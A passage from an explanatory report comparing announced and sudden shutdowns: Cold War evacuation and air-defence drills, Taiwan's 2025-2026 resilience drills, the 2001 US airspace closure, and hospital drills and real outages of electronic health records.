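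The 34-minute result was less reassuring than it appears. At its busiest, the area could hold 200,000 people and 90,000 vehicles, about twice as many people and three times as many vehicles as the streets carried in the test. The organisers had told about 25 people the exact time two days ahead, word got out, and many who knew or guessed it left early. Public works employees stood ready with barricades, which they would not have done in a surprise attack. General hospitals did not take part.

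Portland put its direct cost at about $2,000, excluding the written report. That figure also omits the traffic lights, the volunteers' time and the trade lost by shops that closed for the rest of the day. The city postponed testing the roads outside its limits and the feeding and sheltering of evacuees. Californian officials rehearsed some of this in December 1958, when about 500 families from Solano County travelled to Chico, where local households were to put them up for a night.

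Larger cities would have been harder to evacuate, and an evacuation of 1,000 blocks could not test the problem at that scale. A New York committee estimated in March 1955 that, with an hour's warning, about 3 million of the city's 8 million people might be able to leave only on foot.

### Compulsion and refusal

Portland relied mostly on persuasion, with letters to employers and weeks of publicity, but in 1955 New York State made failing to take cover during Operation Alert a crime punishable by a fine of up to $500 and a year in jail, PBS reports. When the sirens sounded on 15 June, a small group of pacifists, including Dorothy Day of the Catholic Worker movement, sat down in City Hall Park in protest. Police arrested 28 of them, according to the Department of Transportation (PBS gives the number of protesters as 27). They also arrested a pedestrian in Harlem who refused to enter a shelter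 and a truck driver in Brooklyn who refused to leave his truck.

Some of the people responsible for running the drill also refused. The civil defence director in Peoria, Illinois, preferred to leave his volunteers at their regular jobs. A deputy director of civil defence in Washington refused to join the evacuation, called it not a "drill but a show", and lost his job.

Pacifists kept up the protests in New York. The crowds grew sharply in 1960 and 1961, when students and mothers with young children joined. The government held no national drill of this kind after 1961. The protests made the drills harder to defend, but they may not have been the only reason the drills ended. In 1961 the Kennedy administration also moved most civil defence work to the Pentagon and focused on fallout shelters.

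In 1955, however, far more people ignored the drill than protested against it. Their indifference is hard to interpret, because everyone who had read a newspaper knew that no bombs were coming. Obedience in New York is no easier to interpret, because people who take shelter to avoid a fine may act quite differently when the danger is real. Compulsion fills the shelters, and so tests whether they have enough room, but it makes people's behaviour a worse guide to what they would do unprompted.

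### Training the public or managing its fears

Historians disagree about the purpose of these drills. Guy Oakes argues in *The Imaginary War* (1994) that civil defence was largely a way for officials to manage emotion, turning terror of nuclear war into a milder fear that people could live with, so that they would keep supporting deterrence. In *Stages of Emergency* (2007), the theatre historian Tracy Davis treats the exercises as true rehearsals, in which people try out their parts and planners find out what goes wrong.

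The 1955 drill gives each of them some support. The New York Times treated it as a show. In an editorial that the Department of Transportation quotes, the paper praised the drill as a "dramatic demonstration" of the nuclear danger and hoped that the Soviet foreign minister, then visiting New York, had noticed. But calming the public didn't require overloading a bridge in Portland, and the engineers changed their traffic plan because of it. The memorandum on emergency papers stayed secret until 1980, so it can't have reassured the public either. Officials seem to have learned a good deal about their own procedures from these exercises. The case that ordinary people learned much is weaker, since most practised only going indoors and coming out again.

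### Taiwan's drills in 2025 and 2026

Taiwan, which faces the threat of a Chinese invasion, still requires its public to take part in air-raid drills. Before the July 2025 drills, the Taipei Times (2025) reported that there would be 30-minute alerts and evacuation to shelters, with fines of NT$30,000 to NT$150,000 (very roughly US$1,000 to US$5,000) for breaking the rules. On the first day, according to another Taipei Times report (2025), a man in Taichung lost patience at a petrol station and rode off on his scooter. Police stopped him at a nearby junction, and he faced a fine. The All-out Defense Mobilization Agency's *2026 Urban Resilience (Air Defense) Exercises* (2026) lists the same penalties for individuals, companies and schools.

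In August 2026 the authorities also had telecoms operators in 14 cities and counties slow mobile data for 30 minutes, in central Taiwan on 10 August and in the north on 13 August. Focus Taiwan's *Central Taiwan holds urban resilience drill in first mobile data slowdown* (2026) describes this as the first such slowdown. The limit was 256 kilobits per second, enough for little more than text messages, according to the Associated Press' *Taiwan briefly slows its mobile internet to text-only speed as part of defense drill* (2026). At one Taipei metro station, staff shut the gates and held passengers for half an hour, whereas earlier drills had not interrupted the flow of people. President Lai Ching-te apologised for the inconvenience.

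Taiwan's mobile slowdown drill was a partial-live exercise, and critics asked why a simulation would not be enough. *Taiwan's First Mobile Network Slowdown Drill* (Ho and Chen, 2026) found no other country that had deliberately slowed the public's mobile internet for an exercise. South Korea and Japan assume a failure and practise the repair while ordinary service continues. A South Korean official told Ho and Chen that "deliberately shutting down a live communications network during a drill is effectively impossible", because it would immediately disrupt daily life and industry.

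Athena Tong, a researcher in Japan whom Ho and Chen interviewed, answered that some faults appear only with real users. Millions of people may refresh their pages or redial at once when a network slows, and no group of volunteers can reproduce that. Operators also have to find out whether emergency calls still get through. Tong also saw an emotional benefit, because people who have already lived through a slowdown may be less likely to assume that war has begun when the next one comes. On this view, managing fear is part of the training, so the historians' dispute matters somewhat less.

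In *Taiwan urban resilience drills kick off with network slowdown drill*, a marketing professional told Domino Theory that she had silenced the loud alert on her phone and had not known a drill was taking place. An Uber driver expected a rush of requests and bad traffic once the network came back.

Tong thought a single half-hour slowdown would remain largely symbolic unless Taiwan also tested longer disruptions, its outlying islands and its satellite and microwave backups. CommonWealth Magazine's *Taiwan Should Test Its Resilience Plans Until They Break* (2026) also called for the next exercises to put the systems under stress. The public would have to do much more in a longer test, since most people can wait out 30 minutes without mobile data and without a fallback.

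## Operation Sky Shield: grounding civil aviation across North America

Operation Sky Shield is the clearest historical case of a full-live shutdown for an exercise. The American and Canadian governments stopped civil flying from the Arctic to the Mexican border three times so that their air forces could practise fighting off Soviet bombers. The shutdowns lasted six hours in September 1960, 12 hours in October 1961 and five and a half hours in September 1962. Apart from emergency flights, airliners, cargo planes and private aircraft stayed on the ground everywhere except Hawaii.

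NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, needed civil aircraft out of the sky because airliners could not fly safely among hundreds of bombers that were jamming radar and dropping chaff, a metal-coated fibre that clutters radar screens. Civil aviation really did stop, but the organisers were not studying how North America would cope without it.

### The cancelled exercise of 1959

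The first attempt, a NORAD exercise called Skyhawk planned for 4 October 1959, failed because the Canadian government had not agreed to it (McKercher and Sayle, 2017, *Skyhawk, Skyshield, and the Soviets*). President Eisenhower approved the plan on 5 August, and by 14 August officials from both countries were discussing how to close the airspace. None of them had told the Canadian prime minister, John Diefenbaker. At a cabinet meeting on 26 August, Diefenbaker demanded to know how plans to stop civil flights had got so far without his permission. He also feared that the exercise would alarm Canadians and seem threatening to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who was about to visit the United States.

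Diefenbaker then asked whether NORAD could change the exercise so that it did not interfere with civil flights. His letter, in the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Canada to the Department of State* (1959), is an early request for a less disruptive format. Eisenhower replied that Skyhawk could not proceed without the grounding, and cancelled the exercise.

The two governments tried again that November. They agreed that civilians would oversee the planning, that either side could withdraw, and that they would announce the exercise well in advance so that neither Moscow nor the public would mistake it for a response to a crisis. The long notice was partly a diplomatic precaution, but it later limited what Sky Shield could show. Canada gave its final approval in June 1960, after a summit with Khrushchev broke down.

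### Notice, exemptions and cost

The US Defense Department announced the first exercise in late July 1960 and promised airlines about eight weeks to adjust their schedules, according to Smithsonian magazine's *This Is Only a Test*. The grounding ran from 2 a.m. to 8 a.m. Eastern time on a Saturday, when few passengers were flying. Officials still expected it to delay or cancel about 1,000 commercial flights in the United States and 310 in Canada.

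The Air Transport Association, which represented the airlines, surveyed its members afterwards. Fourteen airlines reported 182 cancellations and 100 schedule changes, and nine put their combined costs at roughly half a million dollars. Flying Tiger Line, which carried cargo at night, was affected most. The association promised to keep cooperating but asked for at least 90 days' notice next time, and for the exercise to be held on the Saturday night and Sunday morning of a three-day holiday weekend.

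The airlines got only some of this. The 1961 exercise ran from 1 p.m. on an ordinary Saturday, 14 October, to 1 a.m. on Sunday. Airlines and airports had more than two months' notice, according to *Shutdown of National Airspace System Was 'Organized Mayhem'* (2001), in the aviation trade magazine AIN. The 1962 exercise was on a holiday weekend, but it took place in the afternoon, on the Sunday before Labor Day.

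The Federal Aviation Agency (FAA, now the Federal Aviation Administration) issued the legal order, *Prohibition of Flight During Operation Sky Shield II* (1961), on 6 October, eight days before the exercise. The FAA declared public consultation impracticable, although a pilots' association had told its members about the exercise in August. Pilots had to be on the ground or outside the area by the starting time, and had to allow for bad weather and traffic delays.

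The FAA exempted aircraft taking part in the exercise, higher-priority military operations, and flights for health or safety, such as firefighting or medical aid. Before taking off, the pilot of an emergency flight had to tell air traffic control the route, altitude, destination and purpose. Because the jamming would affect the FAA's own radar and radios, controllers would give these pilots what information they could but would not keep them clear of other aircraft, which made the flights more dangerous than usual.

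The 1961 exercise grounded nearly 1,900 airliners and about 70,000 private aircraft, according to Popravak's *Remembering Operation Sky Shield II, October 14-15, 1961*. Airlines cancelled or delayed 2,900 flights, which the FAA had expected to affect some 125,000 passengers. Popravak puts the cost at $1 million, or about $8 a passenger. That figure is rough at best, because Smithsonian magazine gives the same total for the 1962 exercise, which idled 1,930 scheduled flights. It also looks low for either year, since nine airlines had lost half as much in six hours of one night.

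Airports used the day without flights for open houses and airport work. About 50 of them let the public walk through the parked airliners, and Los Angeles had 40,000 visitors. Workers there finished installing a new control tower, while workers in San Diego cut the power to the terminal and did 12 hours of repairs. By the end of the exercise, airliners were queuing on the taxiways. The first left New York's main international airport at 1:07 a.m., seven minutes after the ban expired.

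The exercise was more dangerous than grounding civil aircraft. A B-52 bomber disappeared over the Atlantic with its crew of eight, and these were the only deaths in the three exercises.

### What the air forces found

NORAD wanted to know whether radar would detect the bombers and whether fighters and missiles would reach them. The two governments assured citizens that their defences were 99 percent effective, and NORAD's planners considered the 1960 exercise satisfactory, according to Aircraft's *The airborne services* (1960). NORAD's commander, General Laurence Kuter, praised the 1961 exercise in grand terms but would not give it a score. When a British newspaper reported in January 1963 that British bombers had got through the defences, the US Air Force secretary called the story "completely without foundation".

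Officials kept the results secret until 1997, when they declassified most of them. According to Smithsonian magazine, almost half the low-altitude attacking flights escaped detection. Of the flights that radar initially detected, 40 percent then evaded tracking by changing formation or altitude. The defenders would have intercepted no more than a quarter of the bombers. SAGE, the computer network that combined the radar reports, tracked less than a third of the distance flown within its coverage. Chaff disrupted it so badly that operators had to go back to tracking by hand. They could not keep up, and the attackers stayed hidden until they were within bombing range.

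These were serious failures, and it is hard to see how a tabletop exercise could have measured them. The score of one in four was only approximate. Some bomber crews flew lower than their instructions allowed, which made them harder to catch, but NORAD admitted that real attackers would fly lower still, and Kuter pointed out that the exercise left out nuclear explosions and other battle damage. The defenders also knew the date and hour, so a surprise attack would probably have gone worse for them.

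None of this concerned passengers, mail or trade. The airlines' 1961 survey covered cancellations, rebooking and costs, which are the problems an airline faces when it has time to prepare. Nobody seems to have asked what happened to urgent freight or how people made urgent trips, such as to a funeral.

The 1962 exercise did test the grounding itself. At 3:05 p.m. the Air Force sent up 319 small training jets from unannounced locations, 263 in the United States and 56 in Canada, to stand in for civil traffic. When the alarm sounded, FAA controllers had to bring them down at civil airports far from the likely target cities. The last jet landed after 49 minutes in Canada and 72 minutes in the United States. This was a simulation within a live exercise. The real airliners were already grounded, so the organisers could surprise the controllers without stranding passengers.

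NORAD planned a fourth exercise for 1963. The commanders of the American bomber force objected that smaller regional simulations gave them better and cheaper training, and NORAD replaced the continental exercise with quarterly regional simulations.

### The closure of 11 September 2001

The next complete grounding came without notice. On the morning of 11 September 2001, hijackers flew airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon, and the FAA cleared the airspace in stages. The first big decision came from Mike McCormick, who managed the FAA's New York air traffic centre and closed the airspace over the city on his own judgement, according to Embry-Riddle's *What Do We Do Tomorrow?*. The centre stopped departures at 9:06 a.m. and two minutes later ordered aircraft already in the air to leave. The FAA's administrator stopped departures nationwide at 9:26. At about 9:42, after the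 attack on the Pentagon, the national operations manager, Ben Sliney, ordered every aircraft to land at the nearest airport.

More than 4,500 aircraft were in the air. According to *Shutting Down the Sky* (Dwyre, 2021), a history from the US National Archives, the last commercial and private flights had landed by 12:16 p.m., about two and a half hours after the order. AIN reported that the last airliner over the mainland landed later, at 2:07 p.m. Based on the National Archives' figures, controllers landed about 17 times as many aircraft as in the American half of the 1962 test, in roughly twice the time.

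It is doubtful that they owed any of this to Sky Shield. The Cold War procedures had survived on paper in a plan called SCATANA, which the FAA and NORAD issued in 1971 after two earlier versions. It set out how controllers should divert civil aircraft in a defence emergency and which flights could take off first. The public record in 2001 showed no field test of any version since autumn 1962. The plan nearly came into use in November 1979, when someone at NORAD mistook a simulation tape for a real attack. Controllers in one region prepared to ground all civil aircraft, and NORAD discovered the error within six minutes.

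In a follow-up soon after the attacks, AIN (2007) found that the grounding closely matched the old SCATANA procedures, but that FAA officials had probably not known the plan existed. A controller who was 25 in 1962 would have been 64 in 2001. Command centre staff described their decisions as ad hoc, and the FAA retrieved SCATANA from its archives only afterwards. The FAA administrator told Congress that the country had never before grounded all its civil aircraft, but the agency later had to acknowledge at least three earlier groundings.

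The resemblance to the old plan is weak evidence that it had been passed down, because almost any controller told to clear the sky would stop departures and send aircraft to nearby runways. Controllers also routinely hold and divert flights in bad weather, which was probably better preparation than a drill 39 years earlier.

The claim that people reinvented the methods on the day is therefore convincing for the stop, but less so for the restart. NORAD still remembered SCATANA. According to *Command Cells Speed Airspace Reactivation*, NORAD's commander put a limited version into effect after the landings, which made it much easier to get aircraft flying again. The written plan had outlasted the people who practised it, but it was useful only to NORAD because only NORAD remembered having it.

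### What the notice concealed

The 2001 closure caused problems that none of the Sky Shield exercises could have shown. AIN reports that parking at major airports filled within minutes and aircraft then backed up along the taxiways. Controllers diverted 120 incoming overseas flights to Canada, where stranded passengers needed emergency housing. FedEx and UPS aircraft could not fly, and the Postal Service withdrew its express mail guarantees. Passenger trains were an obvious substitute, but Amtrak at first cancelled its trains between the north-eastern cities. When it resumed service that evening, it carried nearly twice its usual load.

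Reliable information was also hard to get. So many people visited the FAA's website that hardly anyone could open it, and emailed updates from a business aviation association arrived up to four hours late. When the FAA's site worked again on 13 September, it still showed all 30 major airports as running without significant delays.

Civil aviation restarted slowly. The government reopened the airspace to airlines at 11 a.m. on 13 September, but only for airports that had passed an 11-point security check, and fewer than 100 had done so that morning. Some aircraft and crews were in the wrong cities, so airlines had begun flying them back without passengers on 12 September. By 4:30 p.m. on 13 September, about 250 commercial and cargo flights were in the air. The country normally had 40,000 flights each weekday. A week after the attacks, only 60 percent of commercial flights had resumed.

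In 1961 the airlines had weeks to rebook passengers and put aircraft where they would be needed next. No airliners were in the air when the ban began, and crews were waiting to leave when it ended. Smithsonian magazine attributes the small effect on airlines partly to the advance notice.

Advance notice explains only part of the difference between 1961 and 2001. The 2001 closure lasted about two days instead of 12 hours, and far more people were flying. Many of them were afraid to fly afterward, and that fear contributed heavily to the airlines' mass layoffs and request for a government rescue. Two cases are too few to separate these causes. But some of the harm, such as the full taxiways and the passengers who landed in the wrong country, came directly from stopping flights already under way.

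The harm from an announced stop is best treated as a minimum estimate of the harm from a sudden one. If hospitals had run short of medicines despite two months' warning that aircraft would be grounded, that would have been strong evidence of a dangerous dependence on aviation. The day passed quietly, with tours of the parked jets, but that is much weaker evidence that a sudden stop would be safe.

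## Hospital drills for working without electronic health records

Hospitals often lose their main computer system, the electronic health record, without warning, whereas airlines had weeks to prepare for each Sky Shield grounding. The system stores patients' histories and carries orders, test results and prescriptions between departments. Hospitals also switch it off deliberately for upgrades, and some use the time to practice working without it.

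Most hospitals practise for outages that last hours or, at most, a few days. The University of Vermont Medical Center lost its electronic records for 28 days in 2020. In 2024 Ascension, a chain of 140 hospitals, took more than five weeks to restore electronic records at all its hospitals. Both had downtime procedures and had trained at least some staff to use them, so comparing the drills with the outages shows what a short rehearsal can miss.

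### What stops and what replaces it

Normally a doctor types an order for a blood test, the laboratory's analyser sends the result straight to the patient's record, and a nurse scans each drug before giving it so that software can check it. When the system is off, staff have to do all this by hand. *Contingency Planning* (2025) recommends many of the fallbacks in the table below. It is one of the SAFER guides, which are checklists for using electronic records safely, from the US health department's office for health information technology (ONC).

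| What stops | Fallback | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Orders for drugs and tests | Paper forms | Somebody has to carry the form to the right department and read the handwriting |
| Test results | Telephone, fax or a runner | Laboratory staff have to pick out the urgent results themselves |
| Medication checks | A colleague or pharmacist checks the chart | The colleague has to be free |
| Patient identification | Temporary patient numbers and standard checks | Staff later have to match each number to the right permanent record |
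| Histories and schedules | A read-only copy of the records | It holds only what the hospital chose to store, up to the last update |
| Calls and alerts | Mobile phones, walkie-talkies, loudspeakers | Desk telephones may depend on the failed network |

Laboratory work seems to cause the most trouble during downtime. Researchers who searched 80,381 safety reports from hospital staff found 76 that explicitly described a downtime problem. Almost half of those concerned laboratory orders and results, and another 14.5 percent concerned medication. In 46 percent of the 76 cases, the staff had no downtime procedure or did not follow it, which suggests that having a written procedure does not ensure that staff will use it. These reports cannot show how often downtime harms patients, because people working on paper in a hurry probably leave many problems unreported.

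### Four ways to practise

Hospital managers can use a tabletop exercise to settle who declares a downtime and who then takes charge. In a simulation, staff treat mock patients on paper or run a command centre. *Resilience against IT attacks in hospitals* describes a command-centre exercise at a German university hospital that simulated a ransomware attack, in which criminals encrypt an organisation's data and demand money to unlock it. The police and other authorities sent observers. The researchers knew of no earlier computer-outage exercise at a large German hospital. They left some details out of the paper so that attackers could not exploit the hospital's weaknesses, which also makes it harder for other hospitals to learn from the exercise.

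A hospital can run a partial-live exercise during a planned maintenance window at one site or on one ward. Staff there practise opening the read-only copy of the records and writing on paper, while technicians practise moving the system to a backup site and bringing it back. This adds little disruption because the system would have been off anyway.

An upgrade that makes electronic records unavailable throughout a hospital can serve as a full-live exercise. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* reports a planned shutdown from 2:00 to 3:30 a.m. at a hospital with 1,936 inpatients, 32 emergency patients and four ongoing emergency operations. Managers had told every department in advance, and staff had separate programs for looking up records and prescribing. Although 282 people used the prescribing program, they issued only 22 orders,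 for drugs, laboratory tests and other examinations. Orders took an average of 18 minutes and 40 seconds to carry out.

The shutdown was real and the fallback worked, but 22 orders in 90 minutes is a very light load for a hospital of that size. The hospital ran the test at 2 a.m., during its quietest hours, to protect patients, so the result cannot show whether the same programs would cope as well on a busy morning.

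### What the rules require and what hospitals do

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main American law on the privacy of health data, requires hospitals to have a contingency plan that covers backing up data, restoring it, and continuing critical work in the meantime. The regulations class testing the plan as "addressable", a weaker obligation that gives hospitals some freedom to decide whether testing is reasonable and appropriate for them.

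The SAFER guide is voluntary but much more specific. It advises hospitals to:

- hold an unannounced downtime drill at least once a year, as well as simulated ransomware drills for both clinical and technical staff;
- keep enough paper forms in every patient care area for at least eight hours;
- update the read-only copy at least hourly and test it weekly;
- test the backup computer site every three months and the electricity generator every month;
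- practise a complete restoration from the off-site backup, ideally every month;
- have a way of reaching key staff that does not rely on the same computers as the records.

An unannounced drill avoids the main weakness of Sky Shield, which was that participants had long notice. But nervous hospital managers are more likely to skip this item than any other.

The best survey of actual practice, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Largely Reported Addressing Requirements for EHR Contingency Plans* (2016), is now old. Inspectors sent questionnaires to 400 hospitals in mid-2015, and the weighted response rate was 86 percent. Ninety-five percent of hospitals had a written plan and all of them supplied paper forms, but only 45 percent had trained staff through downtime drills. A quarter tested their backup site every three months. The inspectors did not check the answers, and hospitals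 that were breaking the rules may have been less likely to reply, so the true figures could be lower.

One hospital told the inspectors that it avoided drills because switching off the records unnecessarily would put patients at risk. That is a reasonable objection to a surprise shutdown of the whole hospital, but it doesn't justify never practising on paper, since staff can simulate an outage while the real system is still available for catching mistakes.

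In the year before the survey, 59 percent of the hospitals had an unplanned outage. The usual causes were broken hardware, internet faults and power cuts, and only 1 percent of the affected hospitals blamed hackers. Planning for outages of a few hours made sense for such failures, but a fifth of the affected hospitals had an outage of more than eight hours. Roughly one in eight of all the hospitals surveyed could therefore have used up the recommended stock of forms that year.

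German hospitals also practised rarely. In the survey *Failure of critical infrastructures in German hospitals*, 72 respondents answered a question about exercises for their command staff. About a third had never held one, and another third had held just one in five years.

### How much slower and riskier paper is

The most detailed measurements come from a 300-bed hospital on the American East Coast. Ransomware shut down all its computer systems for about 48 hours in 2016, and restoring them took another 48. *Continuing Patient Care during Electronic Health Record Downtime* (2019) compares the laboratory's paper records from those days with its electronic records from the same period a year earlier, for 15 tests that emergency doctors often order. On average, the time from a sample's arrival to the end of the analysis rose by 20 minutes, or 62 percent. A blood count took 8 minutes longer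 and a magnesium test 36 minutes longer. Four tests were faster, but the researchers had too few downtime records to conclude anything from that.

The real delay was almost certainly longer. Laboratory staff rarely recorded when a result reached the doctor, although their procedures required it, so the researchers could measure only the time until the analysis finished. Interviews with 17 employees at this hospital and another in the same network suggested delays of several hours. The second hospital's paper records were too incomplete to use. The electronic system normally records these times, so a hospital that wants to measure delays during a drill needs observers to write them down.

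The interviews also explain the delays. The laboratory can process about 6,000 tests an hour because only 15 percent of them need manual work. Without the network, every test does, which would mean almost seven times as much manual work at full volume. Doctors and nurses did not know this and kept ordering tests as usual. The laboratory had taken part in some drills for computer failures, but the emergency department had never held a comprehensive one. The laboratory's drills could not help much because the doctors and nurses had not learned to order fewer tests during an outage.

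Some employees knew only part of a downtime procedure and made up the rest, which caused more problems at the shift change. Nurses had no formal downtime training, so they turned to older colleagues who remembered using paper records. Those colleagues had to teach them while caring for their own patients.

Medication errors are harder to compare because electronic prescribing also has errors. Mehta, Sloss and colleagues (2019, *39th International Symposium on Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine*) checked the paper drug charts of 47 critical care patients at a London hospital after an unplanned outage. They found 26 medication errors and one missing allergy. Pharmacists had double-checked the charts at the time, but not consistently.

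Surgery may also take longer when electronic records are down. *Effects of Electronic Health Record Implementation and Barriers to Adoption and Use*, a review of earlier research, cites a comparison in which patients exposed to downtime spent 10 percent longer in the operating room and 4 percent longer in hospital afterwards.

Some outages cause no measurable harm. During a major breakdown at three Swedish emergency departments, workload rose substantially but the effect on crowding varied, according to *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown*. Scantlebury, Sheard and colleagues (2021), in *What are the implications for patient safety and experience*, spoke to 16 staff at an English hospital that had lost its electronic pathology system for three weeks. The hospital recorded no harm to patients, but staff disagreed strongly about how close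 they had come to a serious incident. They relied mostly on informal workarounds despite the hospital's formal guidance. A drill that checks whether people follow the official procedure might therefore be a poor guide to how they will behave in the third week of an outage.

### Vermont, October 2020

On the morning of 28 October 2020, the University of Vermont Medical Center's email, telephones and internet connection failed. At about two in the afternoon, technicians found a note from the attackers, who had encrypted about 1,300 servers and put malicious software on 5,000 other computers. The attackers had not reached the health records, but the hospital's technicians shut the record system down to protect it. They also cut the hospital's connections to the outside world. The case is unusually relevant to shutdown exercises because the hospital lost access to its records through a deliberate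 shutdown.

Nobody seems to have rehearsed the decision to disconnect. Report on Patient Privacy (2022) recounts an interview with Stephen Leffler, the hospital's president, and Douglas Gentile, who ran information technology for its parent network. Leffler said that if a policy set out who could order the disconnection, he hadn't seen it. Gentile told the senior leaders what his team was doing and why, and they agreed at once. Leffler thought it helped that he and Gentile had worked together for years as emergency doctors. A hospital whose leaders barely know its technicians might lose hours on this decision, and a tabletop exercise could settle who can give the order in an afternoon.

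Staff had practised their downtime procedures only for outages of up to 12 hours. The telephones ran through the computer network and failed immediately, so managers bought walkie-talkies from a nearby electronics shop. The hospital also lost its pagers and the tube system that carries items around the building, according to HIMSS, a health technology association. Administrators carried urgent laboratory results to the wards on foot. By about the second day, 3,000 sheets of results covered a conference room, and medical and nursing students were filing them.

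Other faults took days to appear. The hospital had a few "downtime computers", kept off the network, with copies of basic patient information, but they held only three to five days' worth, which was standard advice at the time. Leffler told the U.S. Congress that by the following Monday, the clinics did not know which patients were coming, when, or for what. He went on the television news to ask people to bring all the medical information they had. In the radiotherapy department, staff had to ask arriving patients for their telephone numbers, according to *AAPM working group on cybersecurity report 438*.

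A 12-hour drill could not have revealed this problem, because the copies would still have had days of information left. Managers could have found it in a discussion, without switching anything off, if they had imagined an outage lasting five days and asked what the downtime computers would contain by then.

Cancer patients had some of the worst delays during the UVM Health Network outage. The cancer centre could treat only about a quarter of its usual chemotherapy patients, and staff reconstructed treatment protocols from memory, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *UVM Health Network computer outage disrupted care, left cancer patients in limbo*.

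Some things improved with time. Staff and technicians set up a way to print schedules and basic information from the protected record system, and doctors used their own phones to look up medicines and allergies in a statewide database. On the second or third day, leaders separated the technical and clinical command teams, which had been getting in each other's way. After about two weeks, Leffler said, people became fairly good at working on paper. A short drill tests staff before they have had that much practice, so in this respect it may make a long shutdown look worse than it would be.

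The cost was far higher than that of any drill. Report on Patient Privacy puts it at $50 million, mostly lost patient revenue. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals Put Patients at Risk* gives about $54 million, and Becker's Hospital Review's *Harder than the pandemic by far* gives $65 million.

### Ascension, May and June 2024

Ascension detected its attack on 8 May 2024. The company said its care teams were trained for such disruptions, but several of its nurses disagreed. Marvin Ruckle, a neonatal nurse in Wichita, Kansas, told KFF Health News (*Experts*) that he had received no training for the attack. Nichol Horvat, a neonatal nurse in Baltimore, told The Baltimore Banner that she had trained for outages of hours, not weeks. These accounts could all be true, since a hospital chain can train many of its staff for a short outage and still leave them unprepared for one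 that lasts a month.

Ruckle nearly gave a baby the wrong dose of a narcotic because the paperwork was confusing. Another Wichita nurse, Lisa Watson, almost gave a critically ill patient the wrong drug because she could not scan it. In Horvat's unit, the laboratory lost a baby's blood culture for almost four hours after a paperwork mix-up. An emergency doctor in Detroit described a patient who was given somebody else's narcotic and had to be put on a ventilator. A nurse in Michigan said a woman had died after staff waited four hours for laboratory results that never came. Privacy law prevented reporters from checking these accounts against medical records, and Ascension declined to answer questions about them. The accounts fit the pattern of the safety reports and the laboratory study, but they do not show how often patients were harmed.

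Staff at an Ascension hospital in Rochester, Michigan, thought the company was trying to do too much on paper. At least 125 of them signed a petition asking it to reduce elective surgery and non-emergency admissions temporarily. The hospital in Vermont had limited its work from early in its outage, with the heads of surgery, critical care, cancer treatment and other departments meeting every day to decide whom they could treat safely, whom to send elsewhere and who could wait. Reducing the number of patients is probably the best way to avoid overloading a paper system. Managers can practise this without touching the computers, by working through a real day's list of patients and deciding whom to postpone.

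Postponed and diverted patients still need care, however. Fortune (2024) reported that ambulances in Pensacola, Florida, took patients to other hospitals, and Baltimore also diverted patients. A drill inside one hospital doesn't test the extra work for neighbouring hospitals or the effects on hospitals that depend on its services. The Vermont hospital processed Covid tests for much of the state, so its president had to phone other hospitals to warn them that results would be late.

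Diverting patients to nearby hospitals also depends on those hospitals' computers working. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, including some in hospitals. If a hospital's main computers, its backups and the computers at nearby hospitals all run the same security software, they could all crash together.

### Lost skills and lost routines

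Many young doctors in Vermont had never written an order on paper. On the first day, the head of paediatrics stood at a board and taught the interns how. National Nurses United's *Hard Reboot* reports that nurses at Ascension organised a crash course in paper charting by the end of one nurse's first shift. Horvat had never used a fax machine before the attack.

Any drill in which the interns had to write orders on paper would have exposed this gap within an hour, because it had little to do with how long the outages lasted. Gentile admitted it was hard to get busy people to practise the procedures, however much the hospital encouraged them. The people who most needed the practice had never worked without the technology, so they may not have realised what they could not do.

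Having used paper records before was not enough either. Kris Fuentes, a neonatal nurse in Austin who remembered paper charts, told GBH that her hospital was not ready for such an abrupt change (*How the Ascension cyberattack is disrupting care at hospitals*, 2024). Watson had used paper for about half her career, but found that going back to it was nothing like using it before. She said hospitals no longer had the routines that once got paper orders to other departments promptly.

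Retraining individual nurses would not bring those routines back. A ward can practise filling in paper drug charts by itself, but it can't test whether the charts reach the pharmacy in time unless the pharmacy is also working on paper. Staff would probably learn more from a drill that covers the whole route of an order, even for only a few patients, than from separate drills in each department.

Clinical AI tools could create a similar dependence. ONC's *SAFER Guides* (2025) include new advice on AI-enabled record systems in the guide to organisational responsibilities, but none of the 13 practices on the contingency planning checklist mentions AI. A hospital could follow that checklist and never practise diagnosing patients without AI. Vermont's doctors needed about two weeks to get used to paper. Doctors who have left a clinical judgement to AI for years may well need longer to relearn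 it, but record-system outages provide little evidence about that.

### Restarting and entering the backlog

The Vermont hospital still had work to do after the records were back on. It had good backups, but technicians had to wipe the servers and rebuild the whole infrastructure, which took a month of round-the-clock work. Leffler (2023) reported in *Written testimony* that they then restored more than 600 programs in an order agreed with the clinical staff and finished in early January 2021.

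Ascension restored its records region by region and announced on 14 June that it had finished. But it warned patients in its *Cybersecurity Event Update* that information collected since 8 May might still be missing from their online records until staff added it. The SAFER guide recommends that hospitals have a process for adding such information, including a way to match temporary patient numbers to permanent ones. Ninety-six percent of the hospitals in the 2015 survey had a process for reconciling paper forms.

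A short drill barely tests the process of entering paper records after an outage. After the 90-minute stop with 22 orders, a clerk could have typed everything in quickly. After a month-long outage, staff have thousands of sheets to enter while treating new patients, and a result filed under the wrong name could mislead a doctor long after the outage ends. A hospital could rehearse this without any downtime by giving clerks a few weeks' worth of invented paper charts containing some deliberate mistakes, then checking how long they take and how many of the mistakes they catch.

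## Live disconnection tests at Google, Facebook and Netflix

The largest internet companies deliberately cut off their own servers, data centres and whole regions while people are using them, sometimes several times a week. If a test goes well, users notice nothing because other machines take over the work. Some hospitals, by contrast, avoid downtime drills because switching off a working system might hurt somebody.

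The companies run live tests partly because their systems change too quickly for old test results to stay reliable. Netflix engineers change the running software hundreds of times a day, according to *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017). The system is also too big to copy, so Netflix has no full-size replica to test on. Even a good replica would be somewhat misleading, because simulated customers don't behave quite like real ones.

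Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, founded its disaster-testing programme in 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. Facebook started its own after Hurricane Sandy came within 30 miles of its data centre in Ashburn, Virginia, in October 2012. The storm also came within a few hundred miles of a data centre in North Carolina that held the primary copies of Facebook's main databases. The company had only three major data centres at the time and was not ready to lose one, according to @Scale's *The Evolution of Disaster Recovery at Meta* (2023).

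### Netflix: random failures and evacuated regions

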